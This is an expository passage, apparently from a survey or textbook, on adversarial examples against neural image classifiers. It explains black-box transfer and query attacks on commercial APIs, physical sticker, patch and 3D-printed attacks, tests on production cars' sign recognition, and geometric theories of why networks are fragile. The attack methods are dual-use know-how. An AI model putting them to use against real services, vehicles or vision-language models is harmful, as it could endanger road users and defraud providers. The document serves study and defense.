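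Their first target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on data they uploaded. It was 94.97% accurate, and they never saw its weights or architecture. They trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test images. It was only 81.2% accurate, but 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on it fooled MetaMind's network. They trained another starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, which grew to 6,400 images after six rounds. This substitute was 67.0% accurate, and 78.72% of the examples made on it fooled the network. Both transfer rates are for ε = 0.3, which changes pixels by up to 76 brightness levels. A change that large is easy to see, even if the digit remains readable.

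They repeated the attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression, a simple linear model, as the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that this took only 800 queries, and that examples also transferred between quite different kinds of classifier, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods.

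*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) observes that adversarial examples transfer better from a substitute that has learned the target's decision boundary more accurately, so an attacker can raise the success rate with more effort. A substitute's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well its examples transfer. Papernot and colleagues found that, on a dataset of German traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two substitutes with 71.42%. A substitute can misclassify many signs and still have its boundaries in roughly the right places near the images the attacker cares about.

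### Estimating the gradient from answers

An attacker can also manage without a second network. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can alter the image slightly, see how the probabilities change, and estimate the gradient from that. Doing this one pixel value at a time is slow, because with two queries per value, a single gradient for an ImageNet picture would take about 300,000 queries.

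Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used random directions instead. Let u be a list of random numbers as long as the image. The attacker submits x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small constant, and compares the target label's probability p_t in the two answers. If it is higher for the first image, u points in a useful direction, and if it is lower, the opposite of u does. The average over n directions, each weighted by the difference it made, estimates the gradient:

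g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [p_t(x + σu_i) − p_t(x − σu_i)] · u_i

The estimate is noisy, but it can replace the true gradient in PGD, which needs only a roughly correct direction at each of many steps. Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, with random target labels and ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. They also tested two harder cases in which the attacker sees less.

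| What the attacker sees | Attacks that produced the chosen label | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

When the network reports only its top label, the attacker can't tell how close a photograph of a dog is to being labelled "airplane". The attacker therefore starts with a photograph of an airplane and changes it in stages towards the dog photograph, keeping "airplane" as the top label throughout. If the network doesn't report that label's probability either, the attacker makes many copies of the current image, adds different random noise to each, and counts how many are still labelled "airplane". The attacker uses this count as a substitute score, which is why the attack in the last row needs so many queries.

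At the time, Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its classifiers after a free allowance. At that price, the median attack in the first row would have cost less than $30, and the median attack in the last row about $6,500. Ilyas and colleagues also used the approach for a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with several thousand labels that returned scores for at most ten at a time. A provider can limit or monitor queries, but that doesn't stop an attacker who submits a finished image made using another model.

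### Expectation over transformation

All of this assumes that the attacker can give the network an image file directly. Attacking through a camera is harder because the printer shifts the colours, the sensor adds noise, and the object's size, angle and brightness vary with the scene. Kurakin and colleagues showed that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone held nearly square to the page. Other researchers found that small changes of viewpoint destroyed the effect, and some concluded that physical attacks were no real threat.

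Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes of viewpoint into the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered input x′ that works on average over a whole range of random views r:

maximise the average over r of [ ln p_t(r(x′)) − λ·d(r(x′), r(x)) ]

The first term rewards the target label's probability in the image as the camera would see it. The second penalises the visible difference from the unaltered object in the same view, with d measured in a colour space designed to match human perception. The attacker can't compute the average over all possible views, so at each step they draw a random batch of views, compute the gradient through each, and move x′ in the average direction. Because the objective is an average over views, a pattern that works from only one angle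 improves it very little.

For a solid object, x is the colouring of the surface, and each view is a computer rendering of the object with a random pose, distance, lighting and background. Once these are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step and reused up to 80% of the views from the previous step, because new poses were slow to compute.

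"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" altered 1,000 ordinary images so that Inception-v3 would give each one a chosen wrong label, then tested each under 1,000 random rotations, rescalings and changes of brightness. On average, the network gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated solid objects the figure was 83.4%. The paper also tested a turtle and a baseball made on a colour 3D printer, with patterns computed to allow for camera noise and printing errors as well as changes of view. Each was photographed 100 times from different positions. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and recognised it in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31, and recognised it in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

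An adversarial example that works from a wider range of views generally needs a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues also had Inception-v3's weights, so the turtle shows that an adversarial example can still work when photographed, but not whether it would also fool another network.

### Stickers on signs, and a sticker for everything

Someone who wants to interfere with traffic can put stickers on a stop sign more easily than replace it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) confined the perturbation to a few black and white rectangles that resembled graffiti. They optimised it over synthetic variations and real photographs of signs taken at various distances and angles, and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. They chose where to put the stickers by first computing a perturbation over the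 whole sign, using a norm that concentrates the change in few places, and seeing where those places were.

When Eykholt and colleagues put the stickers on a real stop sign, their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every test photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled while driving towards it. But they had built this classifier themselves, knew its weights, and fed it pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene. They acknowledge that other researchers had tried physical adversarial signs on object detectors, the networks that locate the sign, and had failed to fool them.

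The stickers are also a small change only in a loose sense. Anyone can see them, but they cover only part of the sign and a driver would still stop. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to make the change subtle at all. They optimised a round, brightly coloured sticker over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so that a network would label a picture "toaster" whatever else was in it. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

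A photograph may contain several things, but in image classification only one label counts as correct. Brown and colleagues suggest that the network therefore learns to label whatever stands out most, and that the patch works because it stands out more than any real object. The patch was more effective than a picture of an actual toaster of the same size. Like a universal perturbation, it can be used without knowing the scene, and anyone can print a copy. It was much weaker against a phone app whose model the researchers didn't know, where it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the image.

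### What happens with cars on sale

For safety, what matters is whether adversarial examples can fool an unknown system that sees them through a camera on a moving car. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman tested this with speed-limit signs in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They optimised the signs on their own classifier, using new random views at every step, and made changes only in shades of grey so that they would look like wear or sun damage. They initially guessed that fewer than 5% of the signs would transfer, but they report that the signs consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in drive-by tests.

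However, a test on one car is only weak evidence about others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 car models from leading brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that aim to make a sign undetectable, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and used two public detectors to compute the stickers. Each car recognised stop signs, 25 mph signs or both, which gave 30 combinations to test. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

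The attack worked every time in 2 combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between academic models. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, which suggests that a commercial system can be at least as easy to fool as a research model, and that an attacker can't know in advance which commercial systems will be.

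Wang and colleagues think that memory is one reason for the failures. They showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars they tested still acted on the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there were ten such moments, and a sticker worked 90% of the time at each, independently of the others, the sign would stay hidden in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of passes. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because the car has to accept one only once. With the same ten moments, a fake sign that the car accepts only 10% of the time at each would register in about 65% of passes. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with memory included, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time,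 even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. With four cars and three runs each, the study can't separate the effect of memory from that of other differences between the systems. It does show that an attack's success on a single frame, which most earlier experiments measured, is a poor predictor of what the car will do.

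### Stripes, and a Toyota

Some ways of fooling a machine's vision need no optimisation. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and judges distance by finding the same point in both pictures. The closer the object, the more that point shifts between them. On a striped surface one stripe looks like the next, so the camera can match the wrong stripes and miscalculate the distance. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that simple repeating patterns could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to a commercial camera, the ZED2. In a driving test, half a second of these false readings was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework.

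The patterns worked on three neural networks and two conventional matching algorithms, so learned features aren't needed to explain the failure. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) quotes the project's leader, Sara Rampazzi, as saying that this can "happen naturally", and gives the stripes of a fence as an example. This may be worse for safety than an adversarial example, because it needs no attacker. But it is evidence about stereo vision and shouldn't count as a further success for gradient-based attacks.

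Almost all of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers on equipment they controlled. Papernot and colleagues attacked models in their own accounts, and Wang and colleagues kept other people and vehicles off their car park roof. A case from August 2026 comes closer to real use. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the pattern was meant to confuse Flock cameras, which track vehicles on American roads. Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (2026) attributes the claimed effect to the project's creator, so it is much weaker evidence than a controlled test. None of these cases involved an attacker using an adversarial example to cause a crash.

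### Do larger models solve the problem?

Depth alone made little difference in experiments by Liu and colleagues. When images were perturbed using a single other network, the 152-layer ResNet still classified 19% to 39% of them correctly, and the 50-layer version 17% to 34%. Both networks are tiny by current standards.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are vastly larger, but scale by itself has not removed the problem. Many of them still take in the picture through an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into a list of features. Anyone can download good encoders such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. However large the language model is, the pixels remain continuous numbers that an attacker can adjust using gradients. Researchers have made commercial vision-language models misdescribe pictures by computing perturbations on public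 encoders.

Text is harder to attack by gradient than images are because text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount the way they can brighten a pixel by 3%. Gradients can still suggest which words to swap, and searches that use them have succeeded against language models too.

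## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Researchers have found adversarial examples in networks of many sizes and architectures, so the cause is probably something these networks have in common. One candidate is the large number of pixel values in an image. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and spaces with thousands of dimensions behave in ways that contradict everyday intuition. According to some theorems, adversarial examples are unavoidable in such spaces, but only for data that differ from photographs in important ways.

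### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, which lets thousands of small changes add up, as in the frog-and-truck example. Designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as evidence, because an attack derived from a linear approximation should fail on a network that curves sharply. They did not think the problem was unavoidable. A network with enough hidden units can represent almost any function, including one that stays constant around every training image. But ordinary training does not favour such a function.

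Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the clean image's score is also a sum over all the pixel values. In a larger image, the attacker can change the score by more but also has a larger score to overcome. They tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave 51 times as many dimensions, and training a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 of the pixel range per pixel in both cases.

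They also constructed two classes of image on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to lighten the black half past mid-grey, and by then a person would change their answer too. So linearity in many dimensions is not enough to produce adversarial examples, and it also doesn't explain why twenty small steps did more damage than one large step to the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

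### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a fine checkerboard pattern is nearly absent from natural pictures. A decision boundary can tilt along such a direction with almost no effect on accuracy, because no test image lies far enough in that direction for the tilt to change its classification.

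In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it shrinks a typical image's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was. An attacker can then push the image across the boundary by adding a little of the pattern that natural images lack. Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers tilted most when training put little penalty on large weights. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so the idea applies to deep networks only by analogy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea with the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt.

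In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) make a related argument about manifolds, which are surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space around them. If natural images lie on or near such a surface, many directions lead off it. A network can separate the classes well on the surface but misclassify points just off it, where there was no training data.

### Small errors that are close to everything

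But an attacker doesn't always have to leave the surface. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, in 500 dimensions. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million random points, one network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned each point to its own sphere after every step, so that the true label could not change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, where two random points are typically about 1.41 apart.

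They explained this with a theorem about any classifier. Suppose it mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions. Then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so an error rate of 1% gives 2.33. In 500 dimensions, that makes the distance about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million increases the distance only to 0.21.

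This follows from the case where the errors are kept as far as possible from everything else. A result called an isoperimetric inequality shows that the best arrangement is a single round cap around one pole. But a random point has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly all of the sphere is therefore close to the equator, whichever pole one picks, a fact mathematicians call concentration of measure. A cap that holds 1% of the points has to begin just 0.10 above the equator, which puts it near almost everything.

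Even on the spheres, adversarial examples were not inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary was always an ellipsoid, which suits the task. When trained on an endless supply of new points, it learned a perfect boundary, and neither sphere had any adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of its axes, which an attacker could exploit. The theorem shows that even a tiny error rate implies nearby errors, so it does not apply to a classifier with no errors at all.

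*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies similar reasoning to photographs with random noise added. Adding noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture moves the picture a distance of about 55σ. If the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies and its decision boundary is flat nearby, the boundary is only 2.33σ from the original picture. In two reported cases, this method estimated that the nearest errors were 0.081 and 0.246 away, and an attack found errors at 0.159 and 0.189, respectively. The estimates are within a factor of two of the attack's results, which suggests that many adversarial examples belong to the same regions of error that cause mistakes under heavy noise.

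### Which assumptions fail for photographs

An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube, not on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem for the cube. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and draw a random image from that class. With a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

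the classifier either mislabels the image or gives a wrong label to something within an ℓ2 distance of ε. The number U measures how tightly the class is bunched together, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. In that case, with ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%, however many pixels the images have.

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed instead that a smooth function turns lists of random numbers into images, so a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. These lists concentrate much as points on a sphere do, so most images are close to one that the classifier labels differently. Fawzi and colleagues derived a limit on the robustness of every classifier and proved that some adversarial perturbations must transfer between accurate classifiers.

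Photographs are too tightly clustered for the cube theorem to give a useful guarantee. Suppose every pixel value in a class of CIFAR-10-sized images were random within one half of its range. U would then be 2^3,072, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε exceeded 18, more than ten times the ℓ2 length that the usual ℓ∞ budget permits. Real photographs are clustered far more tightly than this because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

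Shafahi and colleagues proved that replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels leaves the limit on robustness per pixel unchanged, although networks trained in the ordinary way became easier to fool. The number of pixels alone therefore does not determine the limit. They also compared CIFAR-10 pictures with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, which have almost the same number of values. Networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Both datasets have ten classes, so the difference probably comes from the greater variety of the photographs. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question in their title was "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

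Gilmer and colleagues showed that, for MNIST, geometry allows errors to be much farther from the digits than an ordinary network's errors are. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits yet lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. The hypothetical errors were far away because their boundary cut across the direction in which digits vary most. When Gilmer and colleagues instead put a boundary across a direction in which digits hardly vary, it misclassified only 0.01% of them but was 0.084 away on average. Tanay and Griffin described this kind of tilted boundary.

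Some of the theorems also use a looser definition of an adversarial example than usual. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes results that count any nearby change of prediction from results that require the new label to be wrong. The cube theorem is of the first kind. If two classes meet, a perfect classifier has to change its answer at the border, and the theorem counts that change as an adversarial example even where a person would change their answer too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry, but thinks they probably can't explain practical adversarial examples alone.

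Human vision is the best evidence that adversarial examples are not strictly inevitable. A theorem about every classifier would apply to people as well, yet people see a panda in both versions of the photograph. People may have adversarial examples of their own, but these would be hard to find because nobody can compute gradients through a brain. Even so, human vision shows that a system can recognise everyday objects accurately without being sensitive to the particular changes that fool neural networks.

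### How large does a smooth network have to be?

If robust classifiers are possible, they may still be expensive. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many weights a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. For N training images with n values each, and a model with p weights, the constant is at least of the order of

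√(N·n / p)

Merely fitting the data takes about N weights, but keeping the constant small takes about N × n. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the smooth fit would need something like 150 million weights. A model with a hundredth of that number would have a Lipschitz constant at least ten times as large. (These are orders of magnitude, since the law leaves out constant factors.)

This is only a minimum size. A large enough network can fit the data smoothly, but ordinary training may still find a jagged fit, which is consistent with the fact that scale alone has not removed adversarial examples.

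The law also assumes that the data concentrate roughly as points on a sphere do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and argues that about N weights may then be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes extensions to other loss functions and a lower bound of order N^(1/n) for any data within a bounded region. For CIFAR-10 this bound is 1.004, which is practically no constraint. The case for enormous networks therefore depends on how closely photographs resemble the idealised data, and Shafahi and colleagues' results suggest that the resemblance is poor.

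### Relying on a small part of the input

The concentration theorems limit all classifiers alike. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024, published at ICLR 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues instead compared networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. They proved that a network can be only about 1/√n as robust as that classifier, where n is again the number of input values.

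The simplest case has n random points in n dimensions, each with its own label. Every coordinate comes from a standard normal distribution, so each point has a length of about √n and any two are about √(2n) apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest point can withstand any perturbation up to half that distance, which is about 39 when n is 3,072.

Suppose a linear network outputs exactly 1 for each point's own label and exactly 0 for every other label. Its output for label j is a weighted sum of the inputs, and this sum must be zero at the other n − 1 points. The weights must therefore point in a direction at right angles to all of those points, and only one such direction exists. Only the part of point j that lies along this direction affects the network's output.

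Gao and colleagues calculated the size of that part with a QR decomposition, which rewrites a set of points in terms of perpendicular directions, adding one direction per point. The last number on the diagonal of the matrix R gives the length of the part of the final point that is perpendicular to all the others. For random points, this length is the absolute value of a single standard normal number, so it is usually around 1, while the whole point has a length of about 55 when n is 3,072. Subtracting this part lowers the correct output from 1 to 0, and a slightly larger change raises another label's output to 1. With high probability, the whole perturbation stays below a fixed size however large n becomes.

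The result depends heavily on requiring outputs of exactly 0 and 1, although a classifier only needs the other outputs to be lower than the correct label's. A linear network that used each point as the weights for its label would classify all the points correctly, because a random point's dot product with itself is about n and its dot product with another point is only around √n. This network would be almost as robust as the nearest-point classifier. The fragility in this case comes from forcing the other outputs to be exactly zero.

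Trained networks can behave similarly, though. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 points by mixing 12 values of +1 or −1, with the last value as the label, and trained linear networks on them. In 18 of the 20 networks that learned every training point, the weights lined up closely with the theory. Changing the labels these networks assigned took on average 0.36 of the perturbation that the best classifier would withstand, compared with the 0.33 predicted by the theory. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly found that, on their spheres in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62% of the input and still make only about one error in 10¹⁴.

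Gao and colleagues compare two routes between classes for networks in general. The best classifier changes its answer along the straight line to the nearest image of another class. The network's score changes fastest along its gradient, which is at an angle θ to that line. If the gradient stays about the same size, an attacker who follows it travels only about cos θ times as far as one who follows the line. Gao and colleagues tested this on four photographs of English springer spaniels, each paired with the closest available photograph of an Afghan hound. The attack had to travel 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs. The predictions ranged from 3.5% to 8.1%, and one was less than half the measured value.

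Half the pixel distance between two dog photographs is also a doubtful measure of the best possible robustness. The image halfway between them is an overlay of both photographs, not a dog on the border between two breeds, and nobody knows what the best classifier for photographs would do. The experiments therefore support compression as one cause of fragility, but not as "the root cause". A shorter abstract by the same team is more cautiously titled *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

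### The images a network is sure about

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) asked how many different images a network would confidently call a cat. For each class, they defined the network's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all images to which it gives that label with a probability above 0.9.

To sample this set, they started with an image of uniform random noise and followed the gradient to raise the probability of "cat", clipping the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9 and kept the image. After repeating this up to a million times, they estimated the set's dimension mainly with the participation ratio,

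(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 50. A second estimate compared each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound in high dimensions, but it showed the same large gap between networks and photographs.

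| Network | Values per image | Dimension of the network's set | Dimension of natural images in a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network correctly labels 94.78% of clean test images but none of the attacked ones. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8. For CLIP, they required a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption, twice the typical score for a photograph of a cat paired with "an image of a cat". The samples looked like static, and the set of images matching a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom".

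Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment". They argue that it causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space must come close to every image in it. They illustrate this with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of n dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point in the unit cube is approximately

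(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The average squared distance between two random points in the cube is 1/6 along each axis. The ellipsoid has no extent in n − d directions, so each contributes 1/6, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the random point is about √(d/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid extends to about R, so the second term is the square of the gap between these two distances. R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii, which makes the formula rough when d is close to n. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

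Salvatore and colleagues then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had sets that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. In the most robust networks, a few classes had sets of only 80 to 140 dimensions, and some samples from these were recognisable as a deer, a dog or a horse.

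### Does the dimension cause the fragility?

The ellipsoid doesn't explain attacks at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the greatest ℓ2 length this budget allows. The formula also gives a squared distance of at least 470 for a 250-dimensional set, almost as large as the 510 it gives for a 10-dimensional one. Attacks at this budget still fool the most robust networks on many images, although these networks would have little left to gain if robustness depended only on distance from a random point.

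The link across the 18 networks is a correlation, and adversarial training could explain both the robustness and the lower dimension. It makes a network less sensitive to small changes, which raises robust accuracy. The search then has to change the noise much more before the network classifies it as a cat with high confidence, and these larger changes leave more shared structure in the samples, which lowers their measured dimension. With a standard network, the search can stop after changing the noise very little, so the samples can still be nearly random noise, which has close to 3,072 dimensions.

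Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio measures how the collected samples are spread, which depends on how the search finds them. The search also varied, since the more robust networks sometimes needed added noise or momentum. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural photographs and found that the distances closely tracked those from noise and were slightly shorter. This supports their use of noise to measure distance, but it doesn't show that searches from photographs would give the same dimension.

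The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for some networks than for others. Standard networks often give a correct label more than 95% confidence, while robust networks typically give 60% to 70%. The set defined by this threshold therefore leaves out the typical photograph that a robust network labels correctly. An attacker also doesn't need to reach the set, because an attack succeeds whenever a wrong label gets the highest confidence.

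The comparison represents human judgement using only the photographs in a dataset. People also recognise cats in drawings, in photographic negatives and through heavy noise, so the set of images they would confidently call a cat is wider than the figure of ten dimensions suggests. That set would still exclude the static that standard networks classify as cats, so a gap remains between people and networks, though its size is uncertain.

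One of the 18 networks is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim. It has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its sets have between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class. Evidently a network can gain considerable robustness while some of its sets still fill almost the whole space. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce this dimension. A more direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional sets, without showing it any attacked images, and then attack it.

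## Do attacks exploit real patterns in the data or errors in the model?

Geometry can explain why a network's errors lie close to ordinary photographs, but not what the static added to the panda photograph consists of. The static could be a pattern that means nothing outside one network. Tanay and Griffin take roughly this view, since their attacker adds patterns that natural images lack. But the static could also contain patterns that are correlated with gibbons in real photographs, too faint for people to notice but reliable enough for a network to use. In that case, the network is doing what training rewarded, and the attacker has added gibbon patterns to a photograph of a panda.

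In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that a major cause of adversarial examples is that models rely on real patterns in the data, which attacks can fake with small changes to the input. The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, several with new experiments, and the dispute has continued since.

### What counts as a feature

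Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it looks. They take the case of two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1, and scale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

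It is robustly useful if this still holds when an attacker changes each image, within the budget, to make the feature as misleading as possible:

average of [ the lowest y·f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A feature that passes both tests is robust, and one that passes only the first is non-robust. The budget is part of the definition, so the same feature can be robust at 1/255 and non-robust at 8/255. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, because using any correlation with the label lowers the loss.

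### Nine hundred weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset simple enough to analyze by hand. Each input has many weak features and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Suppose there are 900 weak features. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 if the label is +1, or −0.1 if it is −1.

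The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 features also has a mean of 0.1, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or 0.033. That mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 against the label, a fifth of its ordinary random variation, the average moves from 0.1 to −0.1. That is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same shift only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

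After scaling, the average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, which the attack turns into −0.95. The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which the attack reduces to 0.70. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the average, even though it isn't robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier's robust accuracy on their dataset is at most 19 times its clean error rate, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The proof only works if the strong feature is sometimes wrong. A later section considers whether a similar trade-off exists for photographs.

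Thousands of tiny changes add up here, as they did in the frog-and-truck example, but here each weak input also carries real information about the label. Tsipras and colleagues saw signs of this in MNIST, where ordinary training gave some weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label. When they trained a linear classifier on the better-correlated features alone, it was robust even though its training included no adversarial examples.

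Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case related to boundary tilting, in which two classes form clouds of points with the same spread, centred on opposite sides of zero. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by the positive class's mean divided by the variance. Suppose the classes are centred at ±1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and at ±0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The weights are then 4 and 250. A typical member of the positive class scores 4 + 25 = 29, and a shift of 0.2 in the second direction lowers the score by 50, which makes it negative and changes the predicted class. The boundary is tilted towards a direction in which the data hardly vary, much as Tanay and Griffin described, but here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate.

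### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Whether photographs contain such features is a question for experiment. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on the ordinary training images.
2. Pick a target label at random for each training image.
3. Use targeted PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network give the image that label.
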